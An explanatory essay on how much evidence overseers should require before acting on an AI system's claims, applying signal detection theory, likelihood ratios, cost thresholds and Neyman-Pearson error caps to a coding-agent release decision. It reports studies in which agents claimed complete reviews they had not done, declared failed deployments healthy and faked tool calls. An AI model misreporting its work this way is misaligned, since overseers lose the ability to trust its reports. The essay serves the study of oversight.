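# How much evidence to require before accepting an AI system's claims

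## What it means to accept an AI system's claim

AI systems now do a good deal of work that nobody watches step by step, and the people responsible for it often learn what happened from the system's own report. For example, a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands with little human help, might change the code that issues refunds in a company's payments system and report that the tests pass and the change is safe to release. A release engineer must then decide whether to release it. If the engineer accepts the report and it is wrong, some customers may be refunded twice or not at all. Holding back a change that is in fact safe delays a working fix while somebody spends a day re-checking it.

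The agent's statement is a *claim*, a statement by an AI system that someone must decide whether to act on. The engineer is the *overseer*, but a committee, a regulator or a second AI system can also be one. *Acceptance* means acting as if the claim were true, which in this case means releasing the code. Accepting a false claim is a *false acceptance*, and rejecting a true one is a *false rejection*. If the null hypothesis (the assumption that stands until the evidence overturns it) is that the claim is false, statisticians call a false acceptance a Type I error and a false rejection a Type II error.

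Agents' reports are wrong often enough that the engineer's problem is real. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve AI models five review jobs, including a go/no-go decision on releasing a payments service. The service's 221 files contained four planted defects, including a batch-request routine that checked permission for only the first account in the batch. Across the five jobs, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The researchers designed the jobs to be demanding, so the rates would probably be lower on easy tasks.

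AI systems also give inaccurate reports of their work in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports from developers' real sessions. In one case, an agent pushed a fix and declared production "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined an older version and the new one had not started running.

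### Acceptance and belief

An engineer can believe the claim and still decline to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Michael Bratman's example of a person who believes a ladder is stable but may still check it before climbing, because so much depends on it. Conversely, Bas van Fraassen argued that scientists often base research on a theory they do not think is literally true, because it is good enough for that purpose. On this view, to accept something is to stop inquiring and treat the matter as settled, at least until new evidence or a new risk reopens it.

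Belief comes in degrees. The engineer may be 70% sure that the refund code works, or 97% sure. But the engineer must either release it or not, and so needs a rule for turning confidence into a decision. Acceptance also depends on the purpose. Jonathan Cohen, quoted in Jackson (2021), defined accepting a proposition as using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a given context. The engineer might accept the claim for a trial on 1% of customers but reject it for a full release, with the same evidence and the same degree of belief.

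Whether the agent believes its claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if what it says matches the world and honest if what it says matches its beliefs. An agent that sincerely misreads its test log is honest but wrong, and the refunds still go astray. False acceptance covers both honest mistakes and deception, so an overseer can try to reduce it without first settling whether AI systems have beliefs.

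### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose the engineer combines the evidence on each claim into one score, drawing on re-run tests, a second model's reading of the code and the agent's record on similar changes. True claims score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of false claims, because a sound change can fail an unreliable test and tests can miss the fault in a broken one. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, makes the same point about algorithms that flag dangerous air passengers. The scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap however accurate the algorithm is, so somebody has to choose a cut-off, which involves a trade-off.

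Signal detection theory, a statistical framework for yes-or-no judgements on noisy evidence, describes an overseer with two numbers. The *threshold* is the strength of evidence the overseer needs to accept a claim. *Sensitivity* is how well the overseer tells true claims from false ones, whatever the threshold. WISE's *Signal Detection*, a university statistics tutorial, sets out the standard model, in which the scores for true claims form one bell curve and the scores for false claims form another. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves.

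If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, with false claims centred on 0 and true claims on d′, and the overseer accepts any claim that scores above t, the trade-off follows from simple formulas. In them, Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

- False acceptance rate = 1 − Φ(t)
- False rejection rate = Φ(t − d′)

Raising t shrinks the false acceptance rate and increases the false rejection rate. An overseer who accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones has a d′ of about 2.56 and a threshold of about 1.28. With the same evidence and a different threshold, that overseer could get any of these results:

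| Threshold t | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 99% | 41% |
| 1.28 | 90% | 10% |
| 1.64 | 82% | 5% |
| 2.33 | 59% | 1% |

Cutting false acceptances from 10% to 1% raises the share of true claims rejected from 10% to 41%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Better evidence can reduce both error rates. If d′ rose to 4, a threshold halfway between the averages for true and false claims would lower both rates to 2.3%.

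*Signal Detection Theory*, a set of NYU course notes, makes the same distinction for a doctor looking for a tumour on a scan. Training or a second kind of scan gives the doctor more information, which is separate from how readily the doctor says "yes". *Better Decisions through Science*, by Swets, Dawes and Monahan, likewise distinguishes methods that make a diagnosis more accurate from methods that balance the true cases found against the false alarms.

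Yang and colleagues compared two checkers built on the same model, GPT-6 Astra, and gave both the same agent reports and work logs. One was asked in a single line to find unfaithful claims, meaning claims that were false or went beyond the records. The other, FaithDetector, followed a guide to the ways such reports go wrong. The plain checker missed 40% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the faithful ones, while FaithDetector missed 13% and wrongly flagged 2.2%. An overseer who accepted every unflagged claim would have made fewer errors of both kinds by switching to FaithDetector. The logs were identical, so the improvement came from reading them better, though Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels may share some of the detector's errors.

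FaithDetector still wrongly rejected some claims. In one case, an agent claimed that an install command had created a certain file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it.

Overall accuracy doesn't show which of the two numbers has changed. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that when a recommendation came with a longer account of how an AI worker had checked it, some AI overseers rejected sound work more often, while d′ stayed about the same. (The paper counts a rejection as the positive result, so its "false alarm" is a false rejection.) Those overseers could tell good work from bad about as well as before but had become more suspicious, so replacing them with more capable models would address the wrong problem.

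### Base rates and the weight of evidence

The share of accepted claims that are true depends on sensitivity, threshold and the *base rate*, which is the share of submitted claims that are true. If the checker that accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones receives 1,000 claims, 900 of them true, it accepts 810 true claims and 10 false ones, so about 1% of the claims it accepts are false. If only 100 of the 1,000 are true, the same checker, with its sensitivity and threshold unchanged, accepts 90 true claims and 90 false ones, so half of the claims it accepts are false.

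The pattern reverses for rejected claims. From the batch with 900 true claims, the checker rejects 90 true and 90 false claims, so half of its rejections are mistakes. An engineer who saw only these rejections would think the checker useless. From the batch with 100 true claims, it rejects 10 true and 810 false claims, so only about 1% of its rejections are mistakes.

Probability theory has names for the steps in this calculation. The *prior probability* is how likely a claim is before anyone examines the evidence particular to it, and the base rate is the usual starting point. The *posterior probability* is how likely the claim is once the evidence is in. The *likelihood ratio* connects them: it is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The checker accepts true claims nine times as often as false ones, so its acceptance has a likelihood ratio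 of 9. The arithmetic is easiest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If 900 of 1,000 claims are true, the prior odds that a claim is true are 9 to 1, and an acceptance raises them to 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. If only 100 are true, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and an acceptance raises them to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

The same rule shows how strong the evidence must be to reach a given degree of confidence. Suppose the engineer wants to be 95% sure before releasing, which is odds of 19 to 1. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2 is enough if the base rate is 90%, but the ratio has to be at least 171 if the base rate is 10%.

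Much impressive-looking evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong place, so the user's pull request, the proposed change awaiting review, had not received the work. The tests would have passed wherever the agent sent the code, so they were no evidence that it had reached the pull request. Tests of the refund code have a similar weakness if the agent wrote them itself. If it misunderstood the refund rules, it may have built the same misunderstanding into the tests, which would then pass even when customers get the wrong amount.

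Base rates also vary a great deal with the kind of claim. Yang and colleagues' published figures imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 individual claims in their comparison were unfaithful. Claims of a thorough review were false much more often in the harder tests that Smyth and colleagues ran. Agents opened every file in 366 of 1,140 runs and falsely claimed a full review in 409. At most 47% of the claims of a full review were therefore true, assuming the agents made one in all 366 of those runs, and the researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw a single line of it. The two studies differ in too many ways for a close comparison, but an engineer still has reason to start from a lower prior for "I reviewed every file" than for a typical sentence in a work report.

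### What is different about AI claimants

Overseers have always had to judge claims from people who know more than they do, but some of the old safeguards work poorly for AI systems. A human contractor who certifies a payments system spends days on the job and risks their reputation by signing. An AI agent can write the same certificate in seconds, whether the change is good or bad. Smyth and colleagues point out that as a task gets harder or more tedious, finishing it takes more effort, while claiming to have finished it still takes little. Scale makes this worse. In 2021, Evans and colleagues worried about a single system telling personalised falsehoods to millions of people. In offices, the more immediate problem is that AI systems produce work faster than people can check it, which, as Chen and colleagues note, is why organisations give the overseer's job to other AI systems.

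Some claims are also too difficult for the overseer to evaluate. Evans and colleagues compare the extreme case to a hunter-gatherer evaluating the statement that birds evolved from dinosaurs. Much milder cases are difficult too. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observe that checking AI-generated solutions is often hard even for experts in the field. They assembled worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, with expert notes on the errors, partly because a judge can reject a flawed solution without having found the flaw. Such a judge may be relying on superficial cues that will not work on harder problems. In signal detection terms, an overseer who cannot follow the work has a low d′, and changing the threshold cannot make up for that.

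Developers train many AI systems on ratings, by people or by other models, of how good the output looks. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a report admitting to partial coverage may earn a lower rating than one claiming full coverage, in which case training would penalise the admission. They did not test this. They also suggest that the training tasks may instead have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so training did not distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it.

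Some evidence suggests that ratings are to blame. OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it responded by rewarding admissions of failure on impossible tasks. But the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

If training does reward whatever persuades the overseer, it weakens the evidence that the overseer relies on. A tidy summary and a confident tone may have been signs of careful work before training rewarded them, but afterwards they also appear in reports of careless work, and their likelihood ratio falls towards 1. The release engineer then needs evidence that the agent did not help produce, such as tests that someone else wrote or a log of what the agent actually ran. Even a log needs protection from the agent. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation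 group METR into a hacking incident in which agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

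## Setting the threshold by the costs of error

Suppose that releasing faulty refund code would cost the company $90,000 in wrong payments and repairs, and that holding back a sound change would cost it $10,000 in delay. The release engineer gives the agent's claim a probability p of being true. If the engineer accepts it, there is a 1 − p chance of losing the $90,000, so the expected cost (the cost multiplied by its probability) is 90 × (1 − p), in thousands of dollars. If the engineer rejects it, the expected cost is 10 × p. Accepting is cheaper when

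90 × (1 − p) < 10 × p

which holds whenever p is above 0.9. At 0.95, accepting costs 4.5 on average and rejecting costs 9.5. At 0.8, accepting costs 18 and rejecting costs 8.

With C_FA for the cost of a false acceptance and C_FR for the cost of a false rejection, the same steps lead to a general rule. Accept when

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

Each cost is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one on the same claim, so C_FR includes any benefit the company misses by not acting.

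The legal scholar John Kaplan derived this rule for juries in a 1968 article, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process". In *The Uncertainty of Proof*, Ligertwood explains that a juror who thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. A juror who thinks the two errors are equally bad should convict if it is above 50%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to AI models taking a test that awards 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error. A model maximises its expected score by answering only when its probability of being right is above L/(1 + L). A penalty of 9 gives a threshold of 0.9, the same as the engineer's.

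The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. If both were ten times as large, at 900 and 100, the threshold would still be 0.9. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, rejects the common argument that high stakes justify the high bar for criminal convictions, because high stakes also make wrongful acquittals worse, and multiplying both harms by the same factor doesn't change the balance between them. Similarly, a faulty update to a hospital's drug-dosing program could kill patients, but so could leaving a known dosing bug in place. To justify a higher bar for the update than for refunds, someone has to show that false acceptance is worse, relative to false rejection, than it is for refunds.

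### How strong the evidence must be

A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, which is C_FA/C_FR. Since the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, the engineer should accept when

likelihood ratio > (C_FA / C_FR) × prior odds against the claim

The table applies this to the overseer from the previous section with a d′ of 2.56. The likelihood ratio at any score is the height of the curve for true claims divided by the height of the curve for false claims, so each required ratio corresponds to a threshold t on the score.

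| Share of claims that are true | Likelihood ratio needed | Threshold t | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 1 | 1.28 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 in 2 | 9 | 2.14 | 66% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 81 | 3.00 | 33% | 0.1% |

The costs of error are the same in every row. When only one claim in ten is true, the policy that minimizes this overseer's costs rejects two-thirds of the true claims.

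When one error is much worse than the other, that difference can outweigh the evidence. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, imagines a patient with 4-to-1 odds against having a disease and a test that provides no information, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If missing the disease is 100 times as bad as treating a healthy person, the doctor should still treat, because the ratio only has to exceed 0.04. Conversely, if an activity is 80% likely to be harmful but wrongly banning it is 100 times as bad as wrongly allowing it, a regulator needs a ratio above 25 to ban it, so evidence with a ratio of 10 is not enough.

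### Accept, check or reject

The engineer can also pay to find out. Suppose a colleague can re-check the change for $2,000 and never makes a mistake. Checking then costs 2 whatever the answer, because the engineer always makes the right decision afterwards. It is cheaper than accepting outright when 2 < 90 × (1 − p), that is, when p is below about 0.978. It is cheaper than rejecting outright when 2 < 10 × p, that is, when p is above 0.2. So the engineer should:

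- accept without checking above about 0.978
- check between 0.2 and 0.978
- reject without checking below 0.2

A claim with a 95% chance of being true passed the simple rule, but the engineer should now check it, because accepting it unchecked costs 4.5 on average.

If a perfect check costs k, checking is worthwhile when p is between k/C_FR and 1 − k/C_FA. This range disappears once k reaches 9, the expected cost of deciding without a check at p = 0.9, where that cost is highest. If C_FA rises to 900 and C_FR to 100 while a check still costs 2, the range widens to between 0.02 and 0.998. Raising both error costs by the same factor is therefore a reason to check more, although it doesn't change the threshold for an overseer who can't check.

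Pauker and Kassirer set out this three-way choice for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), with one threshold between withholding treatment and testing and another between testing and treating. For example, *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains that in a country where malaria is endemic, fever alone justifies treating a young child if no test is available, because malaria can kill the child and treatment is fairly cheap. An available test is worth using only if its result could change the decision.

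Real checks make mistakes, which narrows the range of probabilities where checking is worthwhile. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas for both thresholds when a test is costly and imperfect. If the engineer's check accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and still costs $2,000, checking is worthwhile only when the claim's probability of being true is between 0.61 and 0.96. The range shrinks mostly at the low end, because the checker might accept a false claim, a $90,000 mistake that rejecting the claim without a check would have avoided. These formulas treat the checker's error rates as fixed. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that they lead to too little testing if the doctor can adjust the test's cut-off to suit the patient's prior probability of disease. An engineer who can tell the checker how strict to be should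 likewise check more often than the formulas imply.

The effort of checking an AI system's output can decide whether the system is worth using. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms this effort may hold back deployment more than the frequency of errors does. Checking a figure that an AI system has copied from a form takes much less effort than finding it, so the system can save effort even if somebody checks every output. When the task requires judgement, checking can take nearly as long as doing the task.

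### When nobody knows the costs

The rule needs two numbers that the engineer may not have. Ligertwood raises the difficulty of quantifying the harms of a wrong verdict, and medicine has the same problem after decades of trying. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to determine the probability at which to treat, and this probability also varies with how individual doctors and patients weigh each risk. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's guidance for its models only ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 1.

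An overseer who refuses to estimate how harmful each kind of error would be still has to set a threshold, and any threshold implies a ratio between the two harms. Someone who insists on 95% confidence is treating a false acceptance as 19 times as bad as a false rejection, whether or not they would defend that figure. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tries to find doctors' thresholds from how they intuitively weigh the harms of the two errors.

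The engineer often needs only a range for how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection. If it is between 4 and 20 times as bad, the threshold lies between 0.8 and 0.952. The engineer can then accept claims whose probability of being true is above 0.952 and reject those below 0.8, and needs a better estimate of the ratio only for claims in between.

A decision may need only a rough estimate of the cost of an error, as *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) illustrates. Its AI model predicts from weather and river data whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm migrating salmon. A second program decides which predictions to send to an expert. The researchers set the cost of a false alarm at 3 and of a review at 1, then varied the cost of missing a hot day from 1 to 500. The share of days sent for review rose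 from 1.7% to 44% by the time a miss cost 100, then levelled off, so someone unsure whether the true cost was 100 or 500 would have ordered about the same amount of review. The estimate mattered more at lower values. Compared with acting on every prediction, selective review had a slightly higher total cost when a miss cost 5, but a 19% lower total cost when a miss cost 10.

### When the probability is wrong

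A correct threshold produces bad decisions when the probability it is applied to is wrong. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told AI models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and let them abstain for a score of zero. The models barely abstained more as the penalty rose. The researchers then made the decision for the models by applying the threshold to each model's stated confidence. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models, but every score was still below zero, so the models would have done better to abstain every time. GPT-4.1-mini reported an average confidence of 91%, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points.

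Those models date from about 2025, and larger models from that period did respond to penalties. Kalai and colleagues found that four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they too scored worse than if they had always abstained. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain when it is unsure but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

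The engineer should therefore estimate p from the share of past claims of this kind, with this much evidence behind them, that turned out to be true, rather than from the agent's own confidence. The record has to come from similar claims, though. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, adjusted small models' confidence to match their accuracy on one set of trivia questions and then applied a threshold of 0.75 to another set. The result was worse than telling the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain".

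High thresholds are especially hard to apply because the estimated chance of error has to be accurate even when it is very small. When a miss cost 100 and a review cost 1, the river system could accept a "safe" prediction without review only if its chance of being wrong was below 1%. Yu and colleagues trained a separate program to estimate that chance, but it had only 1,195 days to learn from, with errors on about 98 of them. The program ranked days by risk slightly better than the prediction model's own confidence did, but decisions based on it cost 0.567 a day, compared with 0.416 for a simple rule based on the model's confidence.

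Small errors in estimating p do limited damage. An error matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold, and the expected loss is then (C_FA + C_FR) times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. If the threshold is 0.90 and the engineer accepts a claim at an estimated 0.92 when the true probability is 0.88, the mistake costs $100,000 × 0.02, or $2,000, on average.

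Large errors are more likely when the claims are unlike anything in the record. Yu and colleagues included a fallback that treats the prediction in an unfamiliar case as at least 50% likely to be wrong. On ten other stretches of river, where the prediction model was wrong between 34% and 83% of the time, the fallback sent every day's prediction for review. This had the lowest cost of the policies they compared at eight of the ten, assuming an unlimited supply of reviewers who never made mistakes. An overseer without a usable record or that many reviewers could instead limit the rate of false acceptance without using a prior, as the next section explains.

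### Costs that do not add up

The rule treats each claim separately, and critics of Kaplan's proposal worried about the effects of a whole system applying it repeatedly. MIT OpenCourseWare's philosophy of law notes, *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, list this among the reasons for concern and credit it to John Rawls.

An AI model may write hundreds of changes and make the same mistake in all of them. Suppose the engineer has 100 changes, each with a 95% chance of being safe. Accepting them all leads to five false acceptances on average and an expected cost of 450, while rejecting them all costs an expected 950. If the changes share a single possible flaw, there is a 5% chance that all 100 are faulty. The average number of false acceptances is still five, so the expected cost is still 450 if costs simply add up. But 100 faults at once might overwhelm the company's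 support staff and cost 20,000 instead of 9,000. The expected cost of accepting the changes is then 1,000, so rejecting the whole batch is cheaper.

This is a reason to apply the rule to the whole batch and to include the harm from simultaneous failures. The engineer also has options that a single claim would not offer, such as releasing five of the changes first to see whether the flaw appears.

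If the colleague can re-check only ten changes a day, every check uses time that another claim might need more. Yu and colleagues show that the best way to use a limited number of reviews is to rank cases by how much loss each review is expected to prevent and review them in that order, stopping before the limit if the next review wouldn't prevent enough loss to justify the time.

### Ruinous and irreversible losses

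As C_FA grows, the threshold approaches 1. If an outcome is infinitely bad, the engineer can never accept a claim that has any chance of leading to it. If rejecting the claim also carries some chance of infinite loss, both expected costs are infinite and the engineer can't use the rule to choose between them.

It is best to treat ruin as a very large but finite cost. If the refund code could bankrupt a company worth $50 million, C_FA is 50,000 and the threshold is about 0.9998. Kaplow remarks in the 2013 paper that even a small probability of disaster may justify refusing a nuclear power plant a licence, and the ordinary rule gives this result without an infinite cost. Small risks of ruin become serious when they are repeated. If each release had a 0.1% chance of bankrupting the company, the chance of bankruptcy over 1,000 independent releases would be 63%. The cost of ruin should therefore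 include everything the company would have earned afterwards.

Showing that a claim is 99.98% likely to be true is very hard, and it is often easier to make the worst outcome impossible. If the payments system stopped automatically after $5,000 of unusual refunds, C_FA would fall to 5 and the threshold to 0.33. A trial on 1% of customers would also limit the loss. Jurors don't have this option because, according to the MIT notes, they can't hold someone partly liable in proportion to the likelihood of guilt.

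Some losses are finite but permanent, such as deleted records. An overseer who rejects a claim today can usually accept it next month, but one who accepts it and deletes the records cannot restore them. Waiting can therefore serve as a check. If a month's delay means a loss of 1 and would reveal the truth, the engineer should accept immediately only above 1 − 1/90, or about 0.989, instead of 0.9. This argument depends on the truth coming out during the delay and on the delay doing little harm, and sometimes the rejection is what cannot be undone.

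### What false rejection costs

Warnings show most clearly why the threshold should depend on the costs of error. Accepting an AI system's warning means taking precautions, and rejecting it means carrying on. Yu and colleagues use illustrative costs of 100 for a missed hot day and 3 for a false alarm. With no option to review, the threshold for accepting "the river is too warm" is then 3/103, or about 3%, and the threshold for "the river is safe" is 100/103, or about 97%. An overseer who required 90% confidence for every claim would ignore most of the warnings worth acting on and accept some reassurances that fell short of the 97% threshold.

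The losses from error can be similarly lopsided when an AI system suggests a discovery, such as a compound that might treat a disease. Accepting the suggestion may only mean paying for a laboratory test. If a wasted test counts as a loss of 1 and a missed treatment as a loss of 99, the suggestion is worth testing when it has more than a 1% chance of being right. A laboratory that required a 50% chance would discard nearly all the leads it should pursue.

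False rejections are also harder to see than false acceptances. A bad release produces angry customers and an incident report, but a rejected warning may go unnoticed until the damage is done, and nobody may ever learn that a rejected lead was sound. Kaplow's 2012 article describes a similar gap in law. Mistaken liability can discourage useful conduct, as when doctors may avoid high-risk patients, but this effect gets less attention than deterrence. The engineer's $10,000 estimate for delay may be too low for the same reason. If the held-back change would also have stopped a fraud costing the company $50,000, C_FR is 60 and the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

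One danger of counting these costs is that a large enough C_FR can justify acting on very weak evidence. Ligertwood describes a man on trial for burglary during a spate of break-ins. A jury might think that freeing him would be disastrous if he committed them all, and that convicting him wrongly would do little harm because he is unemployed, has no family to support and already has a bad reputation. Under Kaplan's formula, the jury could then convict him on slight evidence.

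One problem in this example is whose losses the jury counts, which the section on who should set the threshold discusses. The other is that nobody has tested the jury's estimate of the harm. An AI agent asking to release its change can similarly claim that every hour of delay costs the company a lot of money. The engineer needs evidence for that claim from a source other than the agent before using it to lower the threshold.

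## Fixing a maximum rate of false acceptance

The release engineer may have no record of how often the agent's claims are true and no agreed figure for the harm from each kind of error. Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933) proposed a way to set a threshold without either. The engineer chooses the highest false acceptance rate they will tolerate, written α, and then sets the threshold to accept as many true claims as α allows.

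Neyman and Pearson doubted that a statistical test could show by itself whether any one hypothesis was true. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep errors rare over many uses. As Mayo (1992) stresses, the error probabilities of such a rule describe how often it goes wrong in the long run, not how likely a hypothesis is to be true. With a 1% cap, the engineer will release at most about one in a hundred of the faulty changes that come in, but a released change isn't necessarily 99% likely to be sound.

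Neyman and Pearson left "the investigator" to decide how low the cap should be. They compared the choice to Laplace's question of how many judges should have to vote for a conviction. The answer to that question depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views.

### Why the likelihood ratio gives the best rule

Many rules can meet the same cap. An engineer could meet a 5% cap by accepting 5% of claims at random, but would then accept only 5% of true ones. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best rule is to accept a claim when its likelihood ratio is above a cut-off k, set so that exactly a fraction α of false claims exceed it. No other rule with a false acceptance rate of α or less accepts more true claims.

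Any other rule with the same false acceptance rate would accept fewer true claims. Suppose k is 4, so the engineer accepts only evidence with a likelihood ratio above 4, and a colleague proposes another such rule. The colleague's rule must reject some evidence that the engineer would accept and accept some that the engineer would reject. Since the two rules accept equally many false claims, these two sets of evidence must be equally common among false claims, say 1% each. The evidence that only the engineer accepts has a likelihood ratio above 4, so it accounts for more than 4% of true claims. The evidence that only the colleague accepts has a ratio of 4 or less, so it accounts for at most 4% of them. The colleague's rule therefore accepts fewer true claims.

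The engineer will rarely know the likelihood ratio, but any score that rises whenever the ratio rises leads to the same decisions. A score that leaves out useful information does worse at the same cap. In one of Neyman and Pearson's examples, a statistician has five measurements from a population with a known average and tests whether its standard deviation is larger than assumed. With false alarms capped at 1%, the test misses a doubling of the standard deviation 42% of the time if it measures the spread around the known average, and 49% of the time if it uses the average of the five measurements instead.

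### The price hidden in a cap

Suppose the scores follow the bell-curve model from the first section with a d′ of 2, so false claims are centred on 0 and true claims on 2. The likelihood ratio at a score of t is e^(2t − 2), which rises with t, so the best rule is to accept claims that score above a threshold. The last two columns of the table give the share of accepted claims that are false, for two base rates.

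| Cap α | Threshold t | True claims accepted | Likelihood ratio at t | False share if 1 in 2 claims is true | False share if 1 in 10 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 3.6 | 7% | 41% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 14 | 3% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 65 | 0.7% | 6% |

The engineer can find these thresholds without knowing the base rate or how highly true claims score, because α depends only on the curve for false claims. But each cap still implies how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection. When true and false claims are equally common, the cost rule from the previous section puts the threshold where the likelihood ratio equals C_FA/C_FR. A 5% cap is therefore right if a false acceptance is 3.6 times as bad as a false rejection, and a 0.1% cap is right if it is 65 times as bad.

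The weight that the cap implicitly gives to false acceptances also depends on the base rate. If nine claims in ten are true, a 5% cap implies that accepting a false claim is 33 times as bad as rejecting a true one. If only one in ten is true, it implies that accepting a false claim is 0.4 times as bad, so an engineer who chose 5% because it sounded cautious would be treating false acceptance as the less serious error.

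The cap also doesn't determine what share of accepted claims are false, because that share depends on the base rate too. With a 5% cap, an acceptance has a likelihood ratio of about 13, which is strong enough evidence if half the claims are true. If only one in ten is true, about 40% of the accepted claims are false. The weakest claims that pass have a likelihood ratio of only 3.6, so at that base rate they have about a 29% chance of being true.

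Setting a cap without using a known base rate can be expensive. In the refund code example, accepting a false claim costs $90,000 and holding back a sound change costs $10,000. If nine in ten claims are true, a 1% cap on false acceptances costs an average of about $5,700 per claim, mostly from holding back sound changes. The threshold that minimises expected cost accepts 16% of false claims and costs an average of about $2,900 per claim.

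A cap makes more sense when the base rate is unknown or somebody can manipulate it. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for posts about real strikes on the Chinese platform Sina Weibo, where censors had deleted many of them. Standard classifiers minimise total errors, so they give little weight to a class that has become rare. The five tested missed between 67% and 100% of the real strike posts. With a 20% cap on misses, the same methods missed between 15% and 20%. Random deletion changes how common a class is but not what its members look like, so the best capped rule stays the same.

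### Which hypothesis should be the null

The cap limits only one of the two errors, so it matters which hypothesis is the null. Suppose the coding agent claims that a patch is safe, and a second model reviewing the patch claims that it is dangerous. To be equally strict with both, the engineer caps false acceptance at 5% for each claim. The null is that the patch is dangerous when testing the agent's claim, and that it is safe when testing the reviewer's.

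If the bell curves above describe the scores of dangerous and safe patches, the engineer accepts "safe" when the score is above 1.64 and "dangerous" when it is below 0.36. Between those scores the engineer accepts neither claim, so the outcome depends on what the engineer does by default. If the engineer holds every patch unless someone shows it is safe, 5% of dangerous patches and 64% of safe ones get through. If the engineer releases every patch unless someone shows it is dangerous, 36% of dangerous patches and 95% of safe ones get through.

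The default matters more when evidence is scarce. If the two curves were only half a standard deviation apart, holding by default would block 87% of safe patches, and releasing by default would let through 87% of dangerous ones.

Regulators who clear radioactive sites must choose which hypothesis to treat as the null. Abelquist (2006), in *Advanced MARSSIM Topics*, explains that the null for a site's final survey is that the remaining radioactivity exceeds the release criteria. The US guidance calls this Scenario A, and it also allows a Scenario B with the opposite null. EPA (2015), the US environmental regulator's guidance on clearing materials and equipment, explains that under Scenario A, taking too few measurements makes the regulator more likely to hold back material that meets the criteria. Under Scenario B, it makes the regulator more likely to release material that does not. Scenario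 A therefore gives the party seeking release a reason to collect enough data, while under Scenario B that party may gain from collecting less.

The same reasoning favours "the model is unsafe" as the null hypothesis when an AI developer seeks approval. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the null hypothesis that the model's failure rate is at or above a chosen tolerance, and the developer must produce enough evidence to reject it. This caps the rate of certifying unreliable models but not the rate of failing to certify reliable ones.

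Missing a true warning is often worse than accepting a false one, so for warnings the overseer should cap the rate of missed warnings instead. In the example above, a 1% cap on accepting false warnings would mean dismissing 63% of true ones.

If neither default is acceptable, an overseer can leave the middle cases undecided and investigate them further. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) describes a method that caps each of the two error rates separately among the decided cases, and leaves as few cases undecided as possible. In data on whether criminal defendants reoffend, a standard method that capped one error rate at 25% had a rate well above 25% for the other. The new method kept both rates below 25% in most runs by leaving some cases undecided. In the patch example, holding both errors to 5% of the decided cases would leave about 43% of patches undecided.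 Whether that is an improvement depends on whether someone has time to investigate those patches.

### Many claims at once

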